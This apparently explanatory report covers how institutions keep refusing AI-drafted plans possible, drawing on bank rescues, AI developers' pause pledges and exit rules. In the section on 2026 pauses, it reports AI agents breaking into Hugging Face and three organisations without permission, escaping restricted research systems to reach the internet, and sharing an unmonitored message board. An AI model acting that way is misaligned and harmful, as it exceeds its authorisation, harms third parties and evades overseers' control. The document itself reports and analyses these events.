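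Officials doubted that customers would trust a recapitalised Credit Suisse, and feared that a bail-in days after the American failures would frighten markets everywhere. BusinessLIVE's *Switzerland was right to back Credit Suisse rescue plan, report notes* (2023) reported that Karin Keller-Sutter, the finance minister, also said she had little choice and would not let Switzerland experiment as the first country to close a global bank. Like the official in the hospital game, she would have borne the cost of a refusal, while other countries and later governments would have got most of the benefit.

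Nobody can know whether a bail-in would have caused a wider crisis. Most people interviewed by a Swiss expert group thought the danger was considerably smaller than the government did, and the 13 large investors consulted by the Financial Stability Board had generally expected a bail-in. The Board concluded that its framework was sound because the framework had given Switzerland a workable alternative. That is a generous standard, since the framework is meant to spare governments from putting public money at risk, and the Swiss government put public money at risk although the alternative was ready. According to Global Relay's *How recent bank failures provide lessons for crisis management*, Agustín Carstens, who then ran the BIS, called the American and Swiss results "mixed".

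### Which preparations helped

The loss-absorbing bonds and the planning made refusal possible. FINMA at first needed seven to ten days to carry out a resolution, and it cut this to five. No small savers were known to hold Credit Suisse's loss-absorbing bonds, so a bail-in would not have produced the sympathetic victims who make such decisions hard. The plan may have helped even though nobody used it, because without it the government would have had to accept whatever UBS offered or nationalise the bank.

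Other parts were missing when they were needed. The law allowing the state to lend to a bank in resolution was still a draft, so the government had to introduce it by decree. Staff at the American securities regulator warned that a bail-in could trigger disclosure rules that a bank would struggle to meet over a weekend. The plan also had no way to sell the whole of Credit Suisse during a resolution, because the authorities had thought it too big and complex. In the United States, Silicon Valley Bank had filed its first resolution plan only in December 2022, Signature had filed none, and neither had to issue loss-absorbing bonds. Uninsured depositors were therefore next in line for losses, and the authorities weren't willing to impose losses on them.

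The write-off of Credit Suisse's riskiest bonds came closest to an automatic refusal, because the bonds' terms provided for it if the state stepped in. But a Swiss court ruled in October 2025 that FINMA had no legal basis for ordering the write-off, and FINMA said it would appeal.

Britain had the easiest decision because Silicon Valley Bank's British subsidiary was small and provided no critical services. When the Bank of England announced on 10 March that the subsidiary would go into insolvency, people therefore had good reason to believe it. Buyers came forward over the weekend. On Monday HSBC bought the subsidiary for £1, and its customers kept their deposits. The believable refusal to rescue the bank produced a better offer, as bargaining theory predicts.

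### Where banks and AI planners differ

Governments can get their money back after a bank rescue. Credit Suisse repaid its state-backed loans by the end of May 2023 and UBS gave up its state guarantee in August, so Swiss taxpayers took no loss on either. A health authority that approves a harmful planner can't undo the harm to patients. Giving in could therefore be a much worse mistake with AI than it was in Switzerland.

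A failing bank is also easier to recognise than a harmful plan, because it can't pay the people who ask for their money. The authority in the hospital game knew which versions were harmful. If it instead thought a version had only a 60% chance of doing 300 of harm, the expected harm would be 180, and it would approve when more than 30 hospitals lacked backups, rather than more than 50.

The comparison also assumes that somebody decides for everyone. Suppose instead that each hospital could refuse a new version for itself, and that 3 units of the harm would fall on its own patients. A hospital that cared about them would buy a backup whatever the others did, because a backup costing 1 would prevent an average loss of 1.5. A ministry that oversees one dominant planner is therefore more likely to fall into the trap than a coordinator who can reject her own ward's rota, though she has the separate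 problem that her fall-back decays with disuse.

Replacing an AI planner can be harder than replacing a bank. The FDIC can move deposits to another bank over a weekend because a dollar is worth the same in either, while the Pentagon needed seven months to replace Claude. But an authority that refuses a new version of a planner could let hospitals keep the old one, if the vendor agreed or the law required it, whereas regulators can't restore a bank to its condition before a run.

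Banks want to be rescued, and their owners may profit from the risks that make a rescue necessary. The hospitals gain only the 1 that each saves by not having a backup, so they would probably resist a backup requirement less than banks have resisted capital requirements. An AI developer that has promised to stop work on a dangerous model differs from both because it would lose its own revenue by keeping its promise.

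## Have AI developers kept their promises to stop?

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause work on more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. It withdrew the unconditional form of that promise in February 2026, before it had been forced to choose between pausing and continuing. OpenAI's similar policy lets it relax its requirements if a rival is careless. Both companies nevertheless halted some of their work in 2026, mostly for a few weeks or less and mostly after their own AI agents had acted without permission.

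### The pledge of 2023

Anthropic (2023) made the promise in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, effective 19 September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels according to how much damage they could do, each with its own safety measures. Anthropic wrote that "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its ability to scale outpaced its ability to carry out the measures for the relevant level. By scaling, it meant making AI systems more capable through more computing power or better methods. Anthropic's announcement described any such pause as temporary.

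Anthropic stated in a footnote that it would not be acceptable for its models to pose a catastrophic risk even if other companies' models did, so its pledge applied whatever rivals did. But it had not yet defined the levels above the third, so it was promising to meet standards that it would write later, and it kept a formal process for changing them.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect on 14 May, still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. If Anthropic couldn't put the required safeguards in place immediately, it could use interim measures that kept the risk acceptable, so it didn't automatically have to stop.

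### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide measures "unilaterally". An appendix lists the situations in which the company will still hold back a "highly capable" model, which for now means one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year.

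| Situation | Pledge of 2023 | Version 3.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | Pause until safeguards are adequate | Delay, but only while the lead is significant |
| All close rivals have strong safeguards | Pause until safeguards are adequate | Delay until Anthropic matches them |
| A close rival has weak safeguards | Pause until safeguards are adequate | No promise to delay |

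If Anthropic went ahead because a careless rival would create the risk anyway, it would have to publish that reasoning in a report. If the reasoning played a major role, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, would have to approve the report.

The promise to delay while ahead also lasts only as long as the lead is significant. Suppose Anthropic leads by four months and considers a lead of less than one month insignificant. If it stops while its rivals continue at their usual pace, the promise lapses after three months, even if the safety work needs a year.

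Anthropic (2026) explained the change in a statement published the same day. Its capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial hadn't settled the question, and more powerful models arrived before such studies finished. Governments had also acted slowly. Some safeguards were beyond any single company, since the research organisation RAND considered its highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable states, "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its higher levels to make compliance easy, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

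Anthropic's main argument was that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the newest models. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. The argument resembles the game between the two hospitals that book doctors, in which a hospital does worse by being slow when its rival is fast. It also assumes that Anthropic is more careful than whoever would overtake it, which every developer can believe about itself.

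Critics doubt that a promise conditional on rivals' actions will ever bind. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option "to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". A blogger who works with coding agents called Anthropic's offer to slow down if every rival did the same "a pledge that never has to be kept ..." (techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker*). The objection also applies to version 3.0, because a single close rival with weak safeguards would release Anthropic from any duty to delay.

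In Anthropic's defence, the company might no longer have wanted to keep the old pledge when the time came, and withdrawing it openly did less damage to trust than breaking it would have. By Anthropic's own assessment, the policy, while it lasted, pushed the company to develop better filters against chemical and biological weapons content, which it activated in May 2025 at a reasonable cost. But outsiders learned that the company could withdraw its central promise after 29 months. Anthropic then revised the policy four more times by 8 July, according to the changelog of version 3.4 (Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026)), and it kept the appendix on competitors.

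### OpenAI's clause on rivals

When OpenAI updated its equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025, it wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if "another frontier AI developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". It set four conditions: it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a "more protective" level, presumably than the rival's.

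Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and quoted Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks. One weakness is that the clause could allow large cuts to safeguards. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards score 80 and a rival releases a dangerous model with safeguards that score 40. OpenAI could lower its own to 41 and still be more protective than the rival. The condition about overall risk is supposed to prevent this, but OpenAI decides whether an adjustment meets it. If other developers adopted the same clause, the least careful company's safeguards would determine how far the others could lower theirs.

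OpenAI's clause does at least require an announcement, so outsiders would know when the company had used it. Anthropic's 2023 footnote rejected this kind of comparison with rivals, but since version 3.0 both companies have accepted it in some form.

### Five stops in 2026

The developers made these decisions themselves, unlike the June suspension of two Anthropic models, which the government ordered.

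| Announced | What stopped | What came before | How long it lasted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18 August | OpenAI's reinforcement learning for models it planned to release | Its agents broke into Hugging Face | Two weeks |
| 31 August | Some of Anthropic's training and outside cybersecurity tests | Claude broke into three organisations | Several weeks |
| Late September | OpenAI's training, testing and internal use of its most capable models | A research model reached the internet | 11 days |
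| 28 September | OpenAI's release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Its researchers raised safety concerns | No end reported by 30 November |
| 30 November | The start of training for Anthropic's next model | No incident | At least six weeks |

OpenAI's August halt followed a cybersecurity test that went wrong. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI announced on 21 July that its AI had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion a week earlier. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI had trained models for months while they shared what amounted to a message board, and discovered this only after the attack. OpenAI then paused its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a developer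 rewards a model for completing tasks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says its largest planned run waited until 28 August. It is unclear what the pause cost, and outsiders had no obvious way to check which runs had stopped.

On 30 July, after reviewing 141,000 test runs, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had hacked three unnamed organisations. A month later it said it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning for several weeks. Mills and Sabin (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that the company had previously said it wouldn't need to pause if its guardrails were followed. Again, the company was the main source for the length and extent of the halt.

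OpenAI's September pause was wider but shorter. It came after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to escape from its restricted research systems. Some succeeded by finding unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's set-up, and some reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, barred internet access during the training of its most advanced models, and resumed training on 1 October.

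OpenAI announced the restart only on 23 October (Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026)), so for three weeks the public had no way of knowing that the pause was over. The pause did receive some outside scrutiny. The day before the announcement, the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. They could therefore test the quality of the repairs, but such tests don't certify that training had stopped.

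GPT-6.1 Astra is the only one of the five cases in which a company withheld a finished product that it had planned to sell. OpenAI said it had to balance the model's abilities against its unauthorised behaviour. KTVU mentions no release in the two months that followed. OpenAI sells another model in the series, GPT-6.1 Terra, so it has lost only part of the revenue. Outsiders can easily check whether Astra is on sale, but they can't verify the internal tests that led to the decision to withhold it.

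### The delay announced in November

Anthropic's latest delay is the only one that didn't follow an incident or a worrying test. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company would postpone the start of training for its next model from November to January. He said the reason was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, Anthropic also said that it had moved more than 100 employees from improving its models' capabilities to safety work and fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities.

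The techtrenches.dev article argues that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original start date and nobody will see the new one. It adds that the delay wasn't news. On 26 October, in the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic had told investors that it had put off training a new model for more than a month, and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. A company that misleads investors in such a filing faces legal penalties, so the article accepts that some delay took place. Securities law may therefore be the best outside check on this pause, though it wasn't designed to be one.

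Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait to review each new leading model after training it. During that time, it won't use the model to make future ones more capable. Safety research is exempt, and Anthropic decides what counts.

### Why were these stops easier than the pledge?

The stops that took place were mostly short, and a company could end each one when it was satisfied. The 2023 pledge could have required Anthropic to wait, perhaps for years, for security that RAND considered impossible at the time.

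The companies had also usually seen something go wrong. A break-in at another company is hard to dispute, but the 2023 pledge required Anthropic to stop if tests suggested that a model might become dangerous, and the results were ambiguous. The November delay shows that visible harm isn't always necessary, although it came after months of incidents across the industry. We can't know how often developers considered stopping and decided against it, so a handful of announced stops at two companies can't establish what causes a company to stop.

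The influence of rivals' conduct is harder to assess. Anthropic announced its August halt 13 days after OpenAI announced its own, and *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) compares the two. A company probably gives up less by pausing if a rival has paused, but both companies had just had break-ins and might have stopped anyway.

The stops cost little immediate revenue because the companies could keep selling their existing models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models on 9 November, ten days before its record $81 billion listing. Its shares rose about 7% on the morning of the November announcement, though index funds had to buy the stock that day, which could explain much of the rise. *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026), a blog post, notes that an industry-wide pause would be convenient for a company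 with billions of dollars coming in.

A developer gives up more by holding back a finished model. Amodei said that Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". That is his own estimate, but some loss is plausible if a rival made progress during those months. Mowshowitz concludes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it hurts the company in the short term and sometimes doesn't.

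### Stopping together

A developer loses less by stopping if its rivals stop too. Suppose it values six weeks of extra safety work at 5 points and each month of its lead over a rival at 4. If it stops alone for those six weeks, it loses a month and a half of its lead, worth 6 points, and ends up 1 point worse off. If the rival stops for the same six weeks, the lead is unchanged and the developer is 5 points better off. Each developer must be able to confirm that the other has stopped, or it will suspect that it is stopping alone.

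AI company employees had already signed a letter calling for preparations to slow down if necessary. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) went further and argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities. His plan started with outside evaluators working inside each company with employee-like access, followed by joint limits on pace in democratic countries and then cooperation with China. Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own and has since begun working with them. The evaluators could check whether a training run had stopped, which would answer the complaint that nobody can verify a pause.

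On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. These measures could make companies' safety claims easier to check, but the accord is voluntary and none of these measures commits a company to slow down. A developer that stops would still risk its lead.

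In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei asked for legislation. According to La Nación's summary, regulators could block the training or release of models above certain capability thresholds if their safeguards were inadequate. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build its successor with little human involvement. Such a law would impose on every American developer something like the pledge that Anthropic had decided it couldn't keep alone. American developers could no longer gain an advantage over each other by breaking the promise, but they would still fear losing to developers abroad.

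Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that this isn't enough. He works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and expects that making advanced AI safe will take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed, he would resume as slowly as possible without falling behind.

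Amodei considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first. The disagreement over pausing is largely about how long safety work will take. If it takes months, a domestic law and a modest lead might be enough, but if it takes many years, no American developer or government could wait without China's agreement. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible to build. He names no threshold or test, so Anthropic alone would decide when the promise applied.

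## What keeps refusal a usable option?

An organisation that wants to be able to refuse an AI-drafted plan has to prepare before the plan arrives. It can improve what happens after a refusal, make it easier to stop using the planner, give its staff more time to decide, and settle who will stop the system and when. All of this takes money or effort, and most of the evidence about whether it works comes from fields other than AI.

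### Letting the last plan continue

The simplest way to limit the disruption from refusing a plan is to keep the last approved one in force until somebody approves a new one. Some American states do this with their budgets. Sullivan (2019) examined those states' rules in *Automatic Continuing Appropriations and Government Shutdowns*, written for Minnesota legislators. Minnesota has no such rule, and it closed parts of its government in 2005 and 2011 when lawmakers failed to agree on a budget. The 2011 shutdown cost Minnesota more than it saved, and the state later paid road and bridge contractors about $36 million to settle claims.

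Wisconsin and Rhode Island have automatic budget rules that keep government running when lawmakers miss the deadline. Wisconsin's lawmakers often miss it, but in five decades under the rule they had never been more than about four months late. Rhode Island has had its rule since 1935 and rarely needs it. When both states missed the deadline in 2017, they carried on under temporary arrangements, while four other states faced partial shutdowns, according to NPR. ITR Foundation's *Avoid the D.C. Dysfunction*, a campaign piece for a similar rule in Iowa, argues that the rule would stop a governor or one chamber from threatening a shutdown to get its way. Oregon's safety net for schools weakened its school boards in much the same way.

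North Carolina, which adopted its rule in 2016, fared worse. It had no full budget for the whole fiscal year that began on 1 July 2025 because Republicans in the two chambers disagreed about whether to delay scheduled income tax cuts. WHQR's *NC likely won't have a new budget until at least April* (2026) reported that both chambers met in January for less than two minutes and held no votes. By March, more than 70,000 state employees had missed the raises in a new budget, and cities and counties had to put off some road repairs and other projects, according to WFAE's *North Carolina still doesn’t have a budget* (2026). The secretary of state told colleagues that her workload had doubled since 2017 with almost no extra staff, according to Carolina Journal's *State officials warn NC budget impasse nearing crisis point* (2026). The governor signed a compromise in July 2026, according to Michels's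 *Gov. Stein signs NC budget as a compromise measure with legislators* (2026).

In the opinion column *Budget writers shouldn't hope for miracles*, Hood (2026) saw no emergency. Lawmakers had passed "mini-budgets" for specific needs, and the state was spending 5% more than a year earlier. The rule prevented a shutdown, but Sullivan had warned that it would favour whichever side was closer to existing policy. In North Carolina the tax cuts were already law, so the senators who wanted them had little to lose by waiting.

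If a hospital's old rota suits the coordinator but overworks the junior doctors, she can refuse every improvement and lose nothing herself.

Continuing the old plan at a reduced level is one way to keep up the pressure to agree. Some of the designs Sullivan describes would fund programmes at 80% of last year's level in the first month and 70% in the next. This gives power back to the proposer, as a shrinking fall-back did in the rota example.

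Wisconsin puts the pressure on the negotiators instead. Its lawmakers generally can't pass any other bill that spends more than $10,000 until they pass the budget. A hospital could similarly let the old rota continue but withhold part of the supplier's fee until the coordinator approves a new rota. But managers who want to save money might then encourage her to refuse.

Utah's legislature adopts a base budget within the first ten days of its session, according to the Tax Policy Center, so it has a fallback in place before it debates changes. A hospital could similarly approve a simple standard rota each January and treat every AI draft as an amendment to it, so that rejecting a draft leaves the standard rota in place.

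### A second supplier

A second supplier improves a hospital's alternative to its current AI planner even if the hospital never switches. Suppose the current planner is worth 120 to the hospital and a rival's would be worth 100, but switching would cost 50. The alternative is then worth 50, and if the hospital and its vendor split the gain from staying equally, the hospital keeps 85. If the hospital instead runs one ward in ten on the rival's planner all year, the connections and prompts already work, so switching the other wards would cost only 10. The alternative is then worth 90 and the hospital keeps 105, so the second contract pays for itself if it costs less than 20.

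Two suppliers protect a customer less well if they fail at the same time. ITPro's *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had overlapping outages of two to three hours in early September 2026. If two suppliers are each down 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year, and their failures are unrelated, they will be down together for less than an hour a year. If half of each supplier's outages come from a shared cause, that rises to about 44 hours. More generally, Sienicki and Sienicki say that the number of backups matters less than what the backups depend on.

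Johnny Yu, an analyst at the research firm IDC, told ITPro that customers can keep copies of their prompts but, as far as he knows, can't transfer the state of an existing conversation to another model. ITPro recommends preparing another model, a reduced service or a temporary return to manual work, and testing the arrangement in advance. None of this helps if both suppliers' planners share a preference gap.

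### Staff who practise without the system

A hospital can stop using AI planners altogether only if its staff can still make a rota by hand. Airlines have a similar problem with autopilots. After an analysis of flight data found an increase in manual handling errors, the US Federal Aviation Administration issued a safety alert in January 2013 that encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when appropriate. The alert was advice, so each airline could decide how much practice to allow.

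Hospitals already rehearse working on paper in case their electronic records fail. But these drills usually prepare staff to cope until the system comes back, which may take only a few hours. They don't show whether staff could manage for a month.

Making some rotas by hand for practice gives up some of the software's benefit. In the first rota example, the draft scored 70 and the spreadsheet 55, so a hospital that made every sixth rota by hand would lose 15 points twice a year. If the spreadsheet instead fell into disuse and its score dropped to 20, the coordinator would have to accept drafts scoring as low as 20, when before she could have refused any below 55. A single draft that scored 20 would lose her 35 points, more than the 30 she would lose in a year of practice.

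It is unclear how much practice is enough. Detection among Polish endoscopists fell within three months of their starting to use AI. If the cause was a loss of skill, two rotas a year might be too few.

### Planning to leave a supplier

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act makes banks, insurers and other financial firms plan how they would leave their technology suppliers. The duty covers computing services that support a firm's critical or important functions, according to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. The firm must be able to leave without disrupting its business or harming its service to clients. It must identify alternatives, plan how to move its data and work to another supplier or in-house, and test and periodically review the plan.

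The contract must also include a transition period during which the supplier continues the service, like the one the Pentagon had when it replaced Claude. The firm must be able to end the contract if material changes affect the service, which might include the supplier switching to a cheaper model.

DORA doesn't apply to hospitals, and the exit plans it requires of banks have limits. A bank can comply by naming another AI supplier, even if it keeps no staff who can do the work without AI. A plan that works in a test may also fail in a real exit if other banks are trying to move to the same alternative at the same time.

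### What the EU Data Act changes

The EU's Data Act covers customers of cloud services in every industry. According to its text on EUR-Lex, a provider can't demand more than two months' notice before a customer starts to move, and the move should take no more than 30 days. If that is technically impossible, the provider has 14 working days to explain why and can take up to seven months. The customer can extend the period once. During the move, the provider has to keep the service running and support the customer's exit strategy. From 12 January 2027, it can't charge for the move.

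The ban on charges can also help customers who stay. In the example where moving cost 50, each one-point cut in that cost adds half a point to what the hospital keeps when it renews with its current vendor.

Most of the cost of moving may remain. Market Business News' *EU cloud switching fees end in January* notes that a customer may still have to pay two providers during the move, hire engineers to reconnect its programs and rebuild features that the new provider lacks. A fixed-term contract can still carry a penalty for leaving early. The French cloud company OVHcloud, which gains when customers leave larger rivals, says in TechRadar's *The EU is banning cloud switching fees* that proprietary formats and staff trained on a single system will still hold customers back. Providers can also still charge customers the actual cost of moving data between two clouds used in parallel, so the Act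 does less for a hospital that wants a permanent second supplier.

The ban on charges doesn't apply to a service that a provider has built mostly to one customer's needs and doesn't sell widely. A supplier that writes a rota program for a single hospital can therefore still charge the hospital for leaving, although that hospital probably has the most to lose by doing so.

It is also uncertain whether the Act covers AI planners. Technology's Legal Edge's *The digital decade and its transformative impact on cloud* (2025), a law firm's note, called it unclear whether the switching rules would apply to AI sold as a service. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act*, proposed amendments would keep the ban on charges but exempt some older contracts from most of the other switching duties, including contracts for standard services that a provider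 has largely adapted to one customer. In October 2026 the member states agreed only on their negotiating position on these changes, according to Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026).

### Time to decide

An organisation can require every plan to arrive a fixed number of days before it takes effect. It can also treat silence as refusal, so that a plan nobody has read doesn't start. Both rules are much less disruptive if the old plan continues in the meantime.

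In the earlier example of an expiring draft, the coordinator's draft was worth 60 points, and having a week to wait for a rival's rota was worth 20 to her. Suppose last month's rota, worth 45, stays in force for that week, and the one she chooses then runs for a full month. She loses 15 × 7/30 = 3.5 points by using the old rota for a week instead of the draft. If the ward had no rota that week, which is worth 0, she would lose 14.

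A compulsory wait is sometimes a mistake. If the draft were worth 90, taking a week to compare it would gain only 5 points, while keeping the old rota for that week would lose 10.5, so the coordinator would do better to approve the draft at once. Letting her waive the wait avoids that loss, but her managers or the supplier can then press her to waive it every month. The organisation could instead allow a fixed number of exceptions a year and have a colleague read each plan approved that way afterwards.

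A compulsory wait is also a greater burden when agents draft more plans than people can read, or when rivals don't have to wait too. A trading halt avoids the second problem because all traders have to wait.

### Deciding in advance who stops the system

According to Sienicki and Sienicki, a shutdown plan has to specify what to stop, who can authorise it, how connected systems will respond, and which functions must continue by other means. They distinguish stopping a component from stopping the process it belongs to. If a hospital turns off its rota program, the payroll and theatre-booking software may continue to act on the program's last rota.

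They also point out that automatic limits can act on warning signs before anyone understands the problem. For example, a hospital might set its planner to stop after two rotas in a row break the legal limits on working hours, and allow only the medical director to restart it. She could still give in to pressure to restart it, but she would have to sign an order. The restart decision should belong to somebody whose budget doesn't suffer from a stop, with a named deputy for nights and holidays.

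Testing the plan means working without the planner for a while. This might inconvenience the hospital for a day each year, but the hospital would find out whether the people on the list still work there. Even a workable plan doesn't guarantee refusal, as the Credit Suisse takeover showed.

Tests matter most for backups that nobody uses, because these decay. In the example of a hundred hospitals sharing one planner, the health authority could refuse a harmful version only if no more than 50 hospitals lacked a backup. Suppose 60 have a backup on paper, but a quarter of those no longer work. Then 55 hospitals have none, and a refusal would do 330 of harm to prevent 300. An authority that knows this will approve the harmful version, while one that trusts the paperwork will refuse it and do more harm than it prevents. If the hospitals test and repair their backups, only 40 lack one, a refusal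 does 240 of harm, and the authority can refuse.

### Chips that revert to agreed rules

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider building the fall-back into AI chips. Each chip would carry a protected processor that enforces rules on the chip's use, such as limits on training powerful models. A small group of approvers, probably major states or blocs, would all have to sign each new set of rules. Each set would expire after, for example, three months, to make every user install the latest one.

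If the approvers couldn't agree in time, the chips would lock down. Aarne and Petrie warn that any approver could then demand concessions in return for its signature. An approver that had secretly disabled the mechanism in its own chips could even shut down everyone else's by refusing to sign.

They suggest letting a majority extend the old rules. But with three approvers, two could block an extension that the third wants. Alternatively, the chips could revert to a restrictive baseline that always allows small-scale computing, which they compare to a bill of rights.

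The setter model shows how the choice of fall-back affects the outcome. Suppose the rules cap the size of training runs on a scale from 0 to 10. A cautious state wants a cap of 3 and an ambitious one wants 8. Each prefers caps closer to its ideal, and both must approve any change. The cap has been 6 until now.

| When the old rules expire | Cap if the ambitious state drafts | Cap if the cautious state drafts |
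| --- | --- | --- |
| The chips lock down (0) | 6 | 3 |
| The chips revert to a baseline of 2 | 4 | 3 |
| The old cap of 6 continues | 6 | 6 |

With a lockdown, the result depends heavily on who writes the proposal. A baseline reduces that dependence. If the old cap continues, nobody can change it, which is also the drawback of North Carolina's automatic budget. New evidence of danger might lower the cautious state's ideal to 1, but the cap would stay at 6 because the ambitious state could refuse every reduction without losing anything.

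The ambitious state would presumably see this and argue for a higher baseline, which would move the dispute to the original negotiation. Aarne and Petrie expect that a baseline would be very hard to build into early versions of the chips, and that major states would probably not accept one that kept them from frontier research indefinitely.

### What an institution could measure

An organisation can track how usable its right to refuse is, but each of the obvious measures can mislead.

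| Measure | What it can hide |
| --- | --- |
| Share of plans refused | Refusals that brought back nearly the same plan, or approvals by people who had no alternative |
| Cost of the last refusal | The costlier refusals that nobody dared to make, and losses to patients or colleagues |
| Days needed to leave | Whether the figure means moving to another vendor or giving up AI, and whether anyone has tested it |
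| Share of staff able to do the task unaided | Whether they are on duty when needed, and how good their work is |

The last refusal is likely to have cost less than refusing would in a typical month. Suppose the cost of refusing varies evenly from 0 to 50 points from month to month, and the coordinator refuses only when it is below 10. Her refusals will cost 5 points on average, although refusing in an average month would cost 25. The hospital could also ask her to estimate the cost of refusing in months when she approves the plan.

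Financial firms in the EU already collect some of the information they would need to estimate how many days it would take to stop using a supplier. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires them to keep a register of their technology service contracts and, before signing one for an important function, to consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace. EU supervisors also consider how difficult it would be to move data and work elsewhere when they decide which suppliers are critical. A hospital would need two estimates, one for changing vendors and one for returning to the spreadsheet.

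Having a small share of skilled staff can protect less than it seems to. If four of 20 coordinators can make a rota by hand and two coordinators are on duty at a time, there is only a 37% chance that someone on duty can do it.

The refusal rate is easier to interpret alongside the other measures. A year without refusals probably means that coordinators like the drafts if refusing one would be easy, most coordinators could make a rota themselves, and the hospital could stop using the planner within weeks. The manager who bought the planner has a reason to report reassuring figures, so someone else should run the tests, preferably without warning.
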